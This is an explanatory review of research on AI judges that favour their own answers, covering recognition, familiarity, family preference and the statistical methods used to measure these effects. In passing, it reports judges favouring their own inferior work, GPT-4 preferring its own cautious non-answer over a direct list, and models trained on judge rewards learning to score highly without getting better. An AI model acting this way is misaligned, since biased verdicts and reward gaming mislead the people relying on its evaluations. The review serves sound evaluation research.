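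The judges also favored responses that included images, a bias that resembles the preference for richer answers. Some responses to the reasoning questions included images, such as sketches made while working out the answer, and others were only text. GPT-5 chose correctly 88.2% of the time when only the better response included an image, but only 38.9% of the time when only the worse one did. This 49.3-point gap is comparable to the informativeness bias of GPT-4o. The gap for Gemini 3 Pro was less than 20 points, so a stronger judge can have much less of this bias without being free of it.

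In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) trained a much smaller judge to describe the images first, then list the claims in each response, check them against its description, apply a set of criteria and give its scores. Training rewarded the judge for choosing the right response and for making the same choice when the order was reversed. It averaged 77.0% on the four tasks, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro, but its 76.4% on multimodal reasoning was about three points below Gemini 3 Pro's score.

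The training seems to have mattered more than the order of the steps. Without training, the same instructions raised the original model's accuracy on reasoning from 53.4% to 55.1%. With 500 pairs, that is eight or nine more correct choices, which could easily be chance. The gain on image editing was larger, from 62.4% to 66.2%.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the untrained model with blank images and with images from other pairs, and its accuracy fell close to chance. Zou and colleagues found only a small effect, but half of Kumar and colleagues' test concerned edited images, and a judge cannot tell which of two edits is better without seeing them. When a judge compares two written answers, it can often use their wording to choose between them.

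Trained judges can also do well because their training data included test pairs. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench also appear in RLAIF-V, a collection often used for training. On these pairs, models trained on RLAIF-V reached 80%, compared with 60–64% for models not trained on these pairs. On the other 921 pairs, the RLAIF-V models had no advantage.

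The newest results for a leading model on Multimodal RewardBench 2 cover only two of its tasks. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.1% on created images and 77.4% on edited ones, compared with 74.4% and 74.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in the original study. Written criteria for each judgement raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores to 78.9% and 79.2%. The paper gives no corresponding result for answers to questions about images, where Gemini 3 Pro's 79.5% is still the highest score reported in these studies.

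## What self-preference is, and what might cause it

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs beyond what their quality warrants. A judge that is accurate on average can still be more lenient towards its own answers than towards other models'. "Own" means only that the same model wrote the text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) point out in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that a model can favour text it wrote without recognizing it, and that the term does not imply the model has any notion of itself.

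### Swapped labels and a stranger

Suppose someone asks how to get a coffee stain out of a wool jumper. The judge's own answer starts with a warning to check the care label, lists five numbered steps and ends by offering more help. Another model gives the same advice in one plain paragraph. The judge can't identify which answer it wrote, but it still prefers that one.

This choice has several possible explanations, so we add two more comparisons. In the first, we show the judge the same two answers but falsely label the rival's as the judge's own and the judge's as another model's. In the second, an unrelated model, the stranger, writes an answer in the judge's style, with the warning, the steps and the offer of help. The judge compares this answer with the rival's paragraph, again without labels.

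| Why the judge preferred its own answer | With the labels swapped | With the stranger's answer |
|---|---|---|
| It was better | Prefers the same answer as before | Prefers the stranger's only if it is better |
| The judge recognized it and favours its own work | Switches to the rival's | Prefers the stranger's only if it mistakes it for its own |
| The judge likes the style | Prefers the same answer as before | Prefers the stranger's |

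A judge is right to prefer its own answer when that answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, call this legitimate self-preference. They call self-preference harmful when the judge's own answer is objectively worse.

Self-recognition is an ability, not a preference. A judge could pick out every answer it had written and still grade them all fairly.

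A judge that scores numbered steps highly will favour its own answers when they contain numbered steps, but it will favour anyone else's numbered steps too. A study that measures only the scores will count this as self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether a model prefers a text because the model itself wrote it.

Family preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers by other models from its developer, and it can have any of these causes. For example, the judge may favour a smaller model's answer because the two models share a style, or because it mistakes the answer for its own.

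A judge that chooses a stranger's imitation of its style may prefer the style, or may have wrongly classified the answer as its own. Truthfully labelling the answer as the stranger's would help distinguish these explanations. A judge that favours its own work should then stop favouring the answer, while one that prefers the style should still choose it.

### Early measurements

For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues compared six models' win rates under each judge with their win rates under human voters, leaving out ties. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Because the judges also favoured some other models and the data were limited, they did not conclude that the bias was real. They saw no easy way to run a controlled test, which would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without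 changing its quality.

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which come with summaries written by people. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarized the same articles. Each model then saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, it had to say which was better and which it had written. The researchers asked each question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the model's confidence in its own summary.

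GPT-4 picked out its own summary with 73.5% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones, but not from those by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. All three models preferred their own summaries, most strongly over human ones.

Some evidence of self-preference did not depend on human ratings. When two models compared the same pairs of summaries, one written by each model, their average confidences in their own summaries added up to more than 1. For example, GPT-4 might favour its own summaries with a confidence of 0.7 and GPT-3.5 its own with 0.6. If they agreed about quality, GPT-3.5's figure would be 0.3. But each model may write the kind of summary it considers best and then judge by the same standard, without recognizing its own work.

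Swapping the order of the two summaries also changed which one the model preferred in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2. Averaging over both orders corrects for a general bias toward one position, but for Llama 2 it leaves little information about individual pairs.

### Whether recognition causes the preference

To test whether recognition leads to self-preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to distinguish their own summaries from others, using summaries of 500 articles. Recognition rose above 90%, and self-preference rose with it, roughly linearly. Training on one collection of articles had the same effect on the other.

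Panickssery and colleagues then looked for other explanations. Training might have made the models write better summaries, but judges on average slightly preferred the original models' summaries. The training process itself might also have created the link, so they trained further versions on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. These versions fell on the same line, which the researchers take as evidence against this explanation.

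This suggests, but does not establish, that recognition causes self-preference. The questions about quality and authorship come with the same two summaries and require the same reply, "1" or "2", so a model trained to choose its own summary for one question may also choose it for the other. Training for recognition also made the models generally more confident, and both scores are averages of confidence, so a change in confidence could move them together. The control versions do not rule this out, because their position on the line shows only that the two scores also moved together after other kinds of training.

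Panickssery and colleagues also swapped the labels that told the judge who wrote each summary. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled as their own, as the recognition account predicts. There was no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2. The positive result shows only that a judge responds to being told who wrote a text, which it would have to work out for itself in ordinary use.

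They state that their experiments support the causal claim but do not fully validate it, and that they did not control for the quality of the summaries. When Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) re-tested the summarization result with such a control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, the self-preference disappeared. But *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), which tests ways to disguise authorship, also reports a correlation between self-recognition and self-preference, of 0.63 when the judge's own answer was the worse one.

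### A preference for predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges favour text that is familiar to them. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. If the model gives the successive tokens of a text the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>, then

perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>)<sup>−1/n</sup>

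Suppose an answer about the jumper begins "Blot the stain", each word is one token, and the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.125, 0.5 and 0.25. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the answer begins "Blot the blemish" instead, and the model gives "blemish" a probability of 0.002, the product is 1/8,000 and the perplexity is 20.

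A model usually generates tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for it. A judge that prefers predictable text will therefore favour its own answers, but it will also favour answers from other sources if they are just as predictable to it.

Wataoka and colleagues first measured self-preference in eight judges, using conversations in which people had voted for one of two answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. This 52-point difference was the largest for any judge. Three of the weaker models slightly undervalued their own answers.

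As with informativeness bias, errors in the human votes can inflate this difference. If GPT-4's answer were truly better in 95 of 100 pairs and people voted wrongly on one pair in ten, even a perfect judge would agree with them in only 32% of the pairs where they preferred the other answer. The 52-point difference alone is therefore weak evidence of bias.

The test of familiarity does not depend on this figure. Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by how much the two answers differed in perplexity, then compared how often the judge and people chose each answer. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For four of the six, the pattern was also about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. Several Llama models showed a similar pattern on answers by other models. These results suggest that the judges were influenced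 by how predictable an answer was, rather than by who wrote it.

But the six judges were small models from 2023. GPT-4, which had the largest apparent bias, was not among them because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities, so there is no direct evidence that the explanation applies to it. The comparison also didn't vary perplexity by itself, and a predictable answer may differ from an unusual one in tone, structure or subject.

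One of GPT-4's choices suggests a different cause. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 said it could not see the objects around the user before giving a list, while GPT-3.5 gave a list straight away. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the direct list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may judge answers of similar quality by how well they follow the policies it has learned. It would then favour any answer with the same kind of caution, even if the wording were unfamiliar.

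### Newer tests of recognition and familiarity

Researchers could separate the two accounts by using answers of equal quality and varying both how predictable they are to the judge and whether the judge attributes them to itself. If recognition causes self-preference, the judge should favour text it attributes to itself, however unusual the wording. If familiarity is the cause, it should favour predictable text, even when it attributes that text to another author. Both causes could also contribute. Recent studies each cover part of this design.

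Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had language models judge whether programs would pass particular tests, and checked the verdicts against the results of running the programs. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failing code by the rate at which it wrongly passed failing code from unrelated models. A ratio above 1 indicates self-preference.

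For nine open-weight judges, they then compared only outputs with similar perplexity. Among the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge, the ratio was still 1.48, so familiarity does not seem to explain the whole effect. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the corresponding ratio was only 1.03. The outputs were also only roughly matched, since perplexity still varies within each quarter.

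Recognition made a larger difference. Pombal and colleagues asked the judges whether they had written each output. For code that a judge had written, the ratio was 1.88 when it correctly identified the code as its own and 0.72 when it did not. This fits the recognition account, but the causation could also be reversed, since a judge that overlooks a bug may be more likely to label the program as its own.

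They measured family preference the same way, by comparing a judge's errors on code from related models with its errors on code from unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78 for its own code and 1.62 for Claude Haiku 4.5's, so most of the effect extended to the related model. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had a higher ratio for GPT-5's code (8.95) than for its own (5.97). A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot, so the higher ratio need not reflect a preference for GPT-5.

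In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the judges' writing from the comparison. They had ten models repeatedly choose 20 sentences for a story from a pool of 200 ready-made ones, each describing an event, character, setting or style. The models then graded the selections. A simple program identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so the selections still carried some trace of their source.

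Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. This apparent self-preference disappeared when Chae and colleagues adjusted for the judges' strictness and the quality of the selections, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. They count this as evidence against familiarity as the cause, because each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But they did not measure perplexity, and all the selections were made up of sentences from the same pool. A judge may consistently choose certain sentences even if they are no easier for it to predict.

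They then ran the label swap from the thought experiment on selections that each judge had scored about equally. Labelling a selection as the judge's own rather than another model's raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. Which model had actually made the selection had almost no effect. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but the gap arose in different ways. Compared with its scores for unlabelled selections, Claude Opus 4.7 gave higher scores to selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 gave lower scores to selections labelled as another model's.

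Labelling research proposals as the judge's own also changed their scores, raising them for novelty and lowering them for feasibility. A judge may therefore use the label to infer what the work is probably like, rather than simply favouring its own work.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found a related effect in word-association tests. Models tended to prefer the name of whichever model they took themselves to be at the time. When the tests used pronouns instead of names, the models still preferred "me".

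These results show that a belief about authorship can change a judge's verdict. They are weaker evidence that judges form this belief when nobody tells them who wrote an answer, as in most evaluations. Pombal and colleagues' results suggest that judges do form it with code, but the beliefs in that study were not randomly assigned.

### Preferring machine-written to human-written text

A judge that prefers its own answer to a person's may favor machine-written text in general. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) studied this wider preference in *AI–AI bias*. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write new ones. The same models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend, based on one human-written and one model-written description. The models were given each pair in both orders and were not told who had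 written which description.

The models chose items with machine-written descriptions more often than people did. With descriptions by GPT-4, the results were:

| Item | Models chose the machine-written description | People did |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The difference almost disappeared for film descriptions by GPT-3.5, which the models chose 56% of the time and people 57%. The human figures are also rough, because only 13 research assistants took part, six for each type of item, and they could say they had no preference. Even so, the gap for products is large enough to take seriously.

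Laurito and colleagues describe the effect as discrimination against people. Yu (2025) objects in a published reply, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that nothing in the prompts identified the author, so the models may have favored some feature of the writing that people value less, rather than responding to authorship.

This preference differs from self-preference because the judge need not be the author. In the thought experiment, it would apply equally to the judge, the rival and the stranger, so it would not affect a comparison between any two of them. Comparing a judge's text only with human writing cannot distinguish the two preferences. This may be why the models that Panickssery and colleagues tested seemed to prefer their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human.

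All five models both wrote and chose descriptions, so the data can also show whether each model particularly favored its own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) compares how often models chose their own descriptions over human ones with how often they chose other models' descriptions over human ones. After the analysis accounted for how attractive each writer's text was in general and how much each judge liked machine-written text, the models chose their own only 1.9 percentage points more often. A difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in seven.

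In only four of 15 combinations of writer and type of item did the writer favour its own text more than any other judge did, and chance alone would give three. By contrast, every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a five-point advantage for a model's own text, but it could have missed one of three points or less.

Żatuchin did find a clear advantage in an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. But a passage that a model writes repeats claims the model would already make. The model may therefore favor the passage because it contains those claims, regardless of who wrote it.

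### Effects on rankings and training

Whatever the cause, a judge's preferences can shift a ranking towards models that write like the judge. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes Arena-Hard, an automatic ranking of chat models with GPT-4-Turbo as its default judge. This judge ranked OpenAI's GPT models slightly higher than people did, and Anthropic's Claude models lower.

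On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than the majority verdict of five other judges did, after adjusting for GPT-5's general strictness. GPT-5 led the next model by about 8 points, so it would have come first even without this bonus. But the models in second, third and fourth place were only 2 to 3 points apart, so a 4-point bonus for the third or fourth would have changed the order.

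A model trained with a judge's verdicts as rewards can also pick up habits the judge favors, such as opening with a warning and closing with an offer of help, whether or not they help the user. If the same judge then tests the model, it will reward these habits again, and the model will seem to have improved. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make models learn faster how to get high scores from the judge without getting better at the task, but they have not tested this.

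The cause of self-preference matters here because answers in training data are rarely labelled with their author. A judge that favours its own answers only when they are labelled as its own would not show this bias on unlabelled data, but one that favours predictable text would still pass that preference on to the model being trained, even if it had never seen that model's writing.

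## How to measure self-preference without mistaking quality or difficulty for bias

Counting how often a judge picks its own answers is not enough to measure self-preference, because a good model should pick its own answers often. A perfectly fair judge whose answers are better than its rival's on 70 of 100 questions would pick its own 70 times. A biased judge whose answers are better on only 50 might also pick its own 70 times, so the two would have the same count.

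Chen, Wei and colleagues, who distinguish legitimate from harmful self-preference, measured how often each of 11 judges picked its own answers over those of the same seven models. Judges that were better at a task picked themselves more often, with correlations of 0.80 on mathematics problems (MATH500), 0.82 on multiple-choice questions of fact (MMLU) and 0.77 on programming tasks (MBPP+). Ranking judges by how often they pick themselves would therefore largely rank them by ability.

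### Comparing the judge's choices with the right ones

On tasks like these, a program can check which answers are correct. Chen, Wei and colleagues kept the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct, and calculated two figures:

legitimate share = times the judge rightly picked itself / all times it picked itself

harmful rate = times the judge wrongly picked itself / all times its own answer was the wrong one

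A judge can have a high legitimate share and still have a high harmful rate. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer on MATH500, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still picked it 86% of the time. A strong model is seldom wrong, so it can have a high legitimate share even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right on 95 of 100 questions and always picks itself has a legitimate share of 95% and a harmful rate of 100%.

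No program can check most of the answers that judges grade. For these, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used three uninvolved models as referees: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They call their measure the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge:

DBG score = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the referees give them

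In a comparison of answers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen's win rate was 54.5% according to the referees, 52.3% with Qwen as judge, and 50.0% with Llama as judge. Relative to the referees, Qwen undervalued its own answers by 2.2 percentage points and Llama overvalued its own by 4.5. Without the referees' judgments, Qwen would have appeared to favour itself slightly.

The DBG score depends on how accurate the referees are. On 100 pairs of answers, the referees made the same choice as human annotators 74% of the time. Chance agreement would be 54%, so kappa is only about 0.43. The win rates were much closer, at 66% from the referees and 63% from people, because mistakes in opposite directions cancelled out. The DBG score needs only the win rates, but mistakes that all favour the same kind of writing would not cancel and would distort it.

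The score also depends on how evenly matched the two models are. Chen, Wang and colleagues assume that a judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the gap in quality between the two answers, b is the judge's bias, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ), so

DBG score = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

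A bias of b = 0.5 raises the probability from 50% to 62% when the answers are equally good (δ = 0), a score of 12 points. When the judge's own answer is much better (δ = 3), the same bias raises it from 95% to 97%, a score of only 2 points. Scores are therefore comparable only between pairs of models with similar gaps in quality.

Poor judgement can also produce a high self-preference score. A judge that chose at random would give itself a win rate of 50% even if it deserved 8%, and would score 42 points without favouring anyone. When paired with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger judges are less biased, but the smaller model's high score could also come from poor judgement.

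### Pairs of equal quality

When a gap in quality makes the results hard to interpret, researchers can compare only equally good answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer the same 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equal in quality if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25, the smallest step on the scale.

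Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones. It saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. For a baseline, the model also judged equal pairs by two other models, with one of the two answers named in advance as the target:

bias = rate of picking its own answer twice − rate of picking the target twice

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest bias. It picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, a difference of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative bias, at −0.229, with corresponding rates of 19.3% and 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

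Some of these models were poor judges in general. Yang and colleagues also gave each one 100 pairs in which one answer had scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other. Seven models picked the better answer less than 80% of the time, and four of those were close to chance. Of the 13 that reached 80%, six favoured their own answers, four favoured other models' answers and three were roughly neutral.

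The scores are too imprecise for the equality threshold. The two scorers, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, differed by more than 0.25 on over half of the answers, and by 0.54 on average, so many of the "equal" pairs are probably unequal. Random errors would do little harm, but if the scorers consistently undervalued one model's answers, that model would seem to favour itself when it was only judging better than they did. In a check on cases chosen to be close, human experts agreed with the method 79.8% of the time on whether two answers were equally good.

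Subtracting the baseline does not remove the effect of a judge's taste in style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Their formula counts every outside pair twice, with each answer as the target once. If the judge consistently prefers one of the two answers, whatever its reason, it picks the target in one case and not in the other. The baseline is therefore half the rate of consistent verdicts.

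The judge in the earlier example likes numbered steps in advice about coffee stains. If its own answers always have them and most others do not, it will usually pick its own answer, but the baseline will never exceed 50%. The method will therefore record its liking for numbered steps as self-preference. For the same reason, Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative result may mean that it prefers a style other than its own, not that it treats its own work more harshly.

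To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues had judges pick a winner separately on each of the five qualities and let the majority decide. They tried this on four of the models that favoured themselves, and the bias fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average drop for the other three was less than 20%.

### Separating quality, strictness and favouritism

Comparing only equal answers means discarding all the other pairs. A statistical model can use every answer by estimating how much of a score comes from quality and how much from the judge. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fitted a model of this kind. In simplified form, it is

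judge's score = strictness + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a related model wrote it) + error

The strictness term allows for judges that score all answers higher or lower than people do, and β measures how closely a judge follows the human scores. Self-preference is γ, and family preference is λ. Suppose that strictness is zero, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge should give an unrelated model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

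Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models answer 596 prompts and grade the answers. Three trained people also scored each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and conciseness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The biases were only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, so a bias of that size could change the order of two models.

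The main results held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for length, and when they replaced the human scores with scores from judges in unrelated model families. Removing the two weakest models made the biases slightly smaller.

Errors in the human scores are a more serious problem because they can inflate the estimate here too. Suppose a judge's answers really are 0.04 better than other models' on average, and the judge scores everything correctly. If half of the variation in the human scores is noise, the regression will estimate β as 0.5 instead of 1. It will then attribute only 0.02 of the difference to quality and the other 0.02 to self-preference, which is as large as the biases the study found. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variability among annotators can inflate their estimates. They also assume that judges and people have the same tastes, so a judge's liking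 for its own style can count as self-preference too.

Scores from several judges grading the same work can replace human scores as a measure of quality. Chae and colleagues used the scores of all ten judges to estimate the quality of the story sentences each model selected. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After adjusting for this estimated quality, the average self-preference was 0.181 points, or 0.003 without the two least discerning judges.

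That average does not show that each judge was fair. When Chae and colleagues let the effect differ between judges, the average was still not significantly different from zero, but the effect for individual judges varied by roughly half a point around it. Some may have favoured their own selections while others did the opposite.

A newer study, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a bias in the same direction for every judge. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst, without being told who had written them. For each answer,

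rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the rank bias is 1. Because every judge ranks the same answer, its quality cancels out of the difference. The average rank bias was 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked among the worst.

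The other judges' self-preference inflates this figure slightly. If a judge moves its own answer up by b places, it pushes the other seven down by b places in total, or an average of b/7 each. The average rank bias is then b + b/7, so a result of 1.22 implies that judges moved their own answers up by about 1.07 places. The rank bias was smaller in simulated conversations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62.

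When Ansari and colleagues told the judges which model had written each answer, the bias fell slightly, by 0.094 places. But in Chae and colleagues' experiment, the label "your own selection" raised scores. The results may differ because Ansari and colleagues used model names, and a judge has to recognize which name is its own.

Holding the answer fixed does not remove differences in taste or knowledge. For example, a judge that is mistaken about the right dose of a drug may give the wrong dose in its own answer and then mark correct answers down. It would presumably also reward another model for the same mistake, so researchers have to show it another model's answer with that mistake to tell this apart from self-preference.

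### Swapping in another model's inferior answer

Roytburg and colleagues begin by splitting bias into two parts. Let a be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better, according to an oracle label. Let L be the probability that the judge backs its own answer when it is better, and U the probability that it does so when it is worse. Bias is the rate at which the judge backs itself minus the rate at which it should:

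bias = aL + (1 − a)U − a = (1 − a)U − a(1 − L)

Here (1 − a)U is unearned credit, which the judge gives itself by choosing its own answer when it is worse, and a(1 − L) is unrecognised merit, which it misses by rejecting its own answer when it is better. Suppose the judge's answer is better 60% of the time (a = 0.6), and the judge chooses it with probability L = 0.9 when it is better and U = 0.4 when it is worse. The judge then chooses its own answer at a rate of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. Its bias is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, which is 0.16 of unearned credit minus 0.06 of unrecognised merit.

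A judge may prefer its own inferior answers because it favours its own work or because the question is too hard for it to judge. To separate these causes, Roytburg and colleagues selected questions on which the judge's answer had lost to a reference model's. They replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the reference answer, and asked the judge to choose again. The question was just as hard, but neither answer was the judge's own.

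In the example, the judge chooses its own inferior answer with probability 0.40. If it chooses the substitute with probability 0.35, the excess is 0.05. Only 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 of the 0.16 in unearned credit is then specific to the judge's own answers.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to experiments from four earlier studies, including those by Chen, Wei and colleagues; Chen, Wang and colleagues; and Panickssery and colleagues. They report that, across 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The other 89.6% also appeared when the inferior answer came from another model.

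The 89.6% figure matches the average percentage drop across 50 combinations of a judge and a test, excluding the four that used news summaries. In their plain-language summary, Roytburg and colleagues instead describe it as the share of reported instances in which true self-preference was absent. Judges that preferred the substitutes raise the average drop, which partly hides the judges that preferred their own answers.

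The results in the main table are less one-sided. In 28 of the 54 combinations, the judge backed its own inferior answers significantly more than the substitutes, with average probabilities of about 41% and 31%. In 21 combinations, it backed its own answers no more than the substitutes. In the other five, it backed its own more, but the difference could have been chance.

The control works as intended for judges that guess at random. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had the very high DBG score, chose its own inferior answers with a probability of 49.8% and the substitutes with a probability of 50.0%, so it seems to have been guessing in both cases.

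On news summaries, the preference reversed. GPT-4 favored its own inferior summaries with a probability of 47% to 49%, depending on the collection of articles, and the substitutes with a probability of 67% to 70%. GPT-3.5 showed almost the same pattern. Panickssery and colleagues had found self-preference in these same judges and collections.

The clearest remaining self-preference was in the larger Qwen models. The table gives the excess in percentage points for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes:

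| Size | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | −1.5 | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| 7B | 9.4 | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| 14B | −2.8 | 12.9 | 6.9 |
| 32B | 12.4 | 17.1 | 0.5 |
| 72B | 20.0 | 19.3 | 10.3 |

On MMLU, the excess rises steadily with model size. Results on the other two tests are more erratic, partly because larger models make few mistakes to study. The 72B model's figure for MATH500 comes from only 20 questions. Size does not explain everything, since Gemma 2 9B had an excess of 22.9 points on general instructions.

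### Whether the substitutes are a fair comparison

One wrong answer can be better than another. One solution to a mathematics problem may be sound until an arithmetic slip in the last line, while another may make no sense from the start. A judge that chooses the first more often is showing some discernment, even if it wrote that solution itself. This could affect strong judges most, because a strong model's wrong answers are probably more convincing than a weak model's.

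Roytburg and colleagues tested for this in several ways. They compared how often each judge's answers beat the reference answers with how often the substitute models' answers did, and found a correlation of 0.85. They also repeated the analysis with only the two substitute models closest to the judge in overall accuracy, and again with only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. For the two largest Qwen models, the average excess over the three tests in the table was:

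| Substitutes | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Same wrong answer | 11.8 points | 7.9 points |
| Two models closest in accuracy | 3.9 points | 7.9 points |

Roytburg and colleagues consider these results consistent with their main findings. The excess remains positive, but for Qwen2.5-32B it falls by two thirds when the substitutes come from models of similar ability, and the standard error is then as large as the excess. Differences in the quality of wrong answers may therefore explain some of the remaining excess. The results for pairs with the same wrong answer are harder to explain this way, since the two responses differ only in reasoning and wording. The judge may still prefer its own response because the reasoning is better, because the style is familiar or because it recognizes its own work.

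The same problem could explain the reversal on news summaries. Roytburg and colleagues replaced GPT-4's summaries with ones by newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. A summary by DeepSeek-V3 can lose to the reference summary and still be much better than GPT-4's. The reversal is evidence against the original finding of self-preference, but it does not show that GPT-4 is biased against its own work.

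The control could also understate self-preference if some of the substitutes come from related models that the judge favours too. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis without these substitutes, and the results hardly changed.

They also found that judges were about as uncertain when voting on substitutes as when voting on their own answers, and took this as a sign that self-preference does not drive the votes. But they measured uncertainty by entropy, which does not depend on which answer the judge prefers. A judge that backs its own answer with probability 0.7 and a substitute with probability 0.3 has the same entropy in both cases.

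On open-ended tasks, uninvolved models decide which of the judge's answers are inferior, and they make mistakes. In the tests that use the DBG referees, pairs of referees agreed with a kappa of only 0.60 to 0.68. These mistakes matter most when the judge is much better than the substitute models. Suppose the judge's answers are truly better than the reference on 80 of 100 questions, and the referees are wrong on one question in five. They will mark 16 of the 80 better answers as inferior, along with 16 of the 20 worse ones, so half of the answers they mark as inferior are really better.

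Suppose a substitute model's answers are better on only 40 of the 100 questions. The referees will mark 8 of those 40 as inferior, and 48 of the other 60, so only one "inferior" answer in seven is really better. A perfect judge would back half of its own "inferior" answers but only 14% of the substitute's, and so would appear to favor itself by 36 percentage points. The actual distortion must be much smaller, since the substitute models had similar success rates to the judges. But the uninvolved models may also share a preference, such as for longer answers, and they would then mark down any model that writes briefly.

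MMLU comes with correct answers, so mistaken referees cannot explain the excess measured on it, which is 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. These two models are among the strongest judges in the study.

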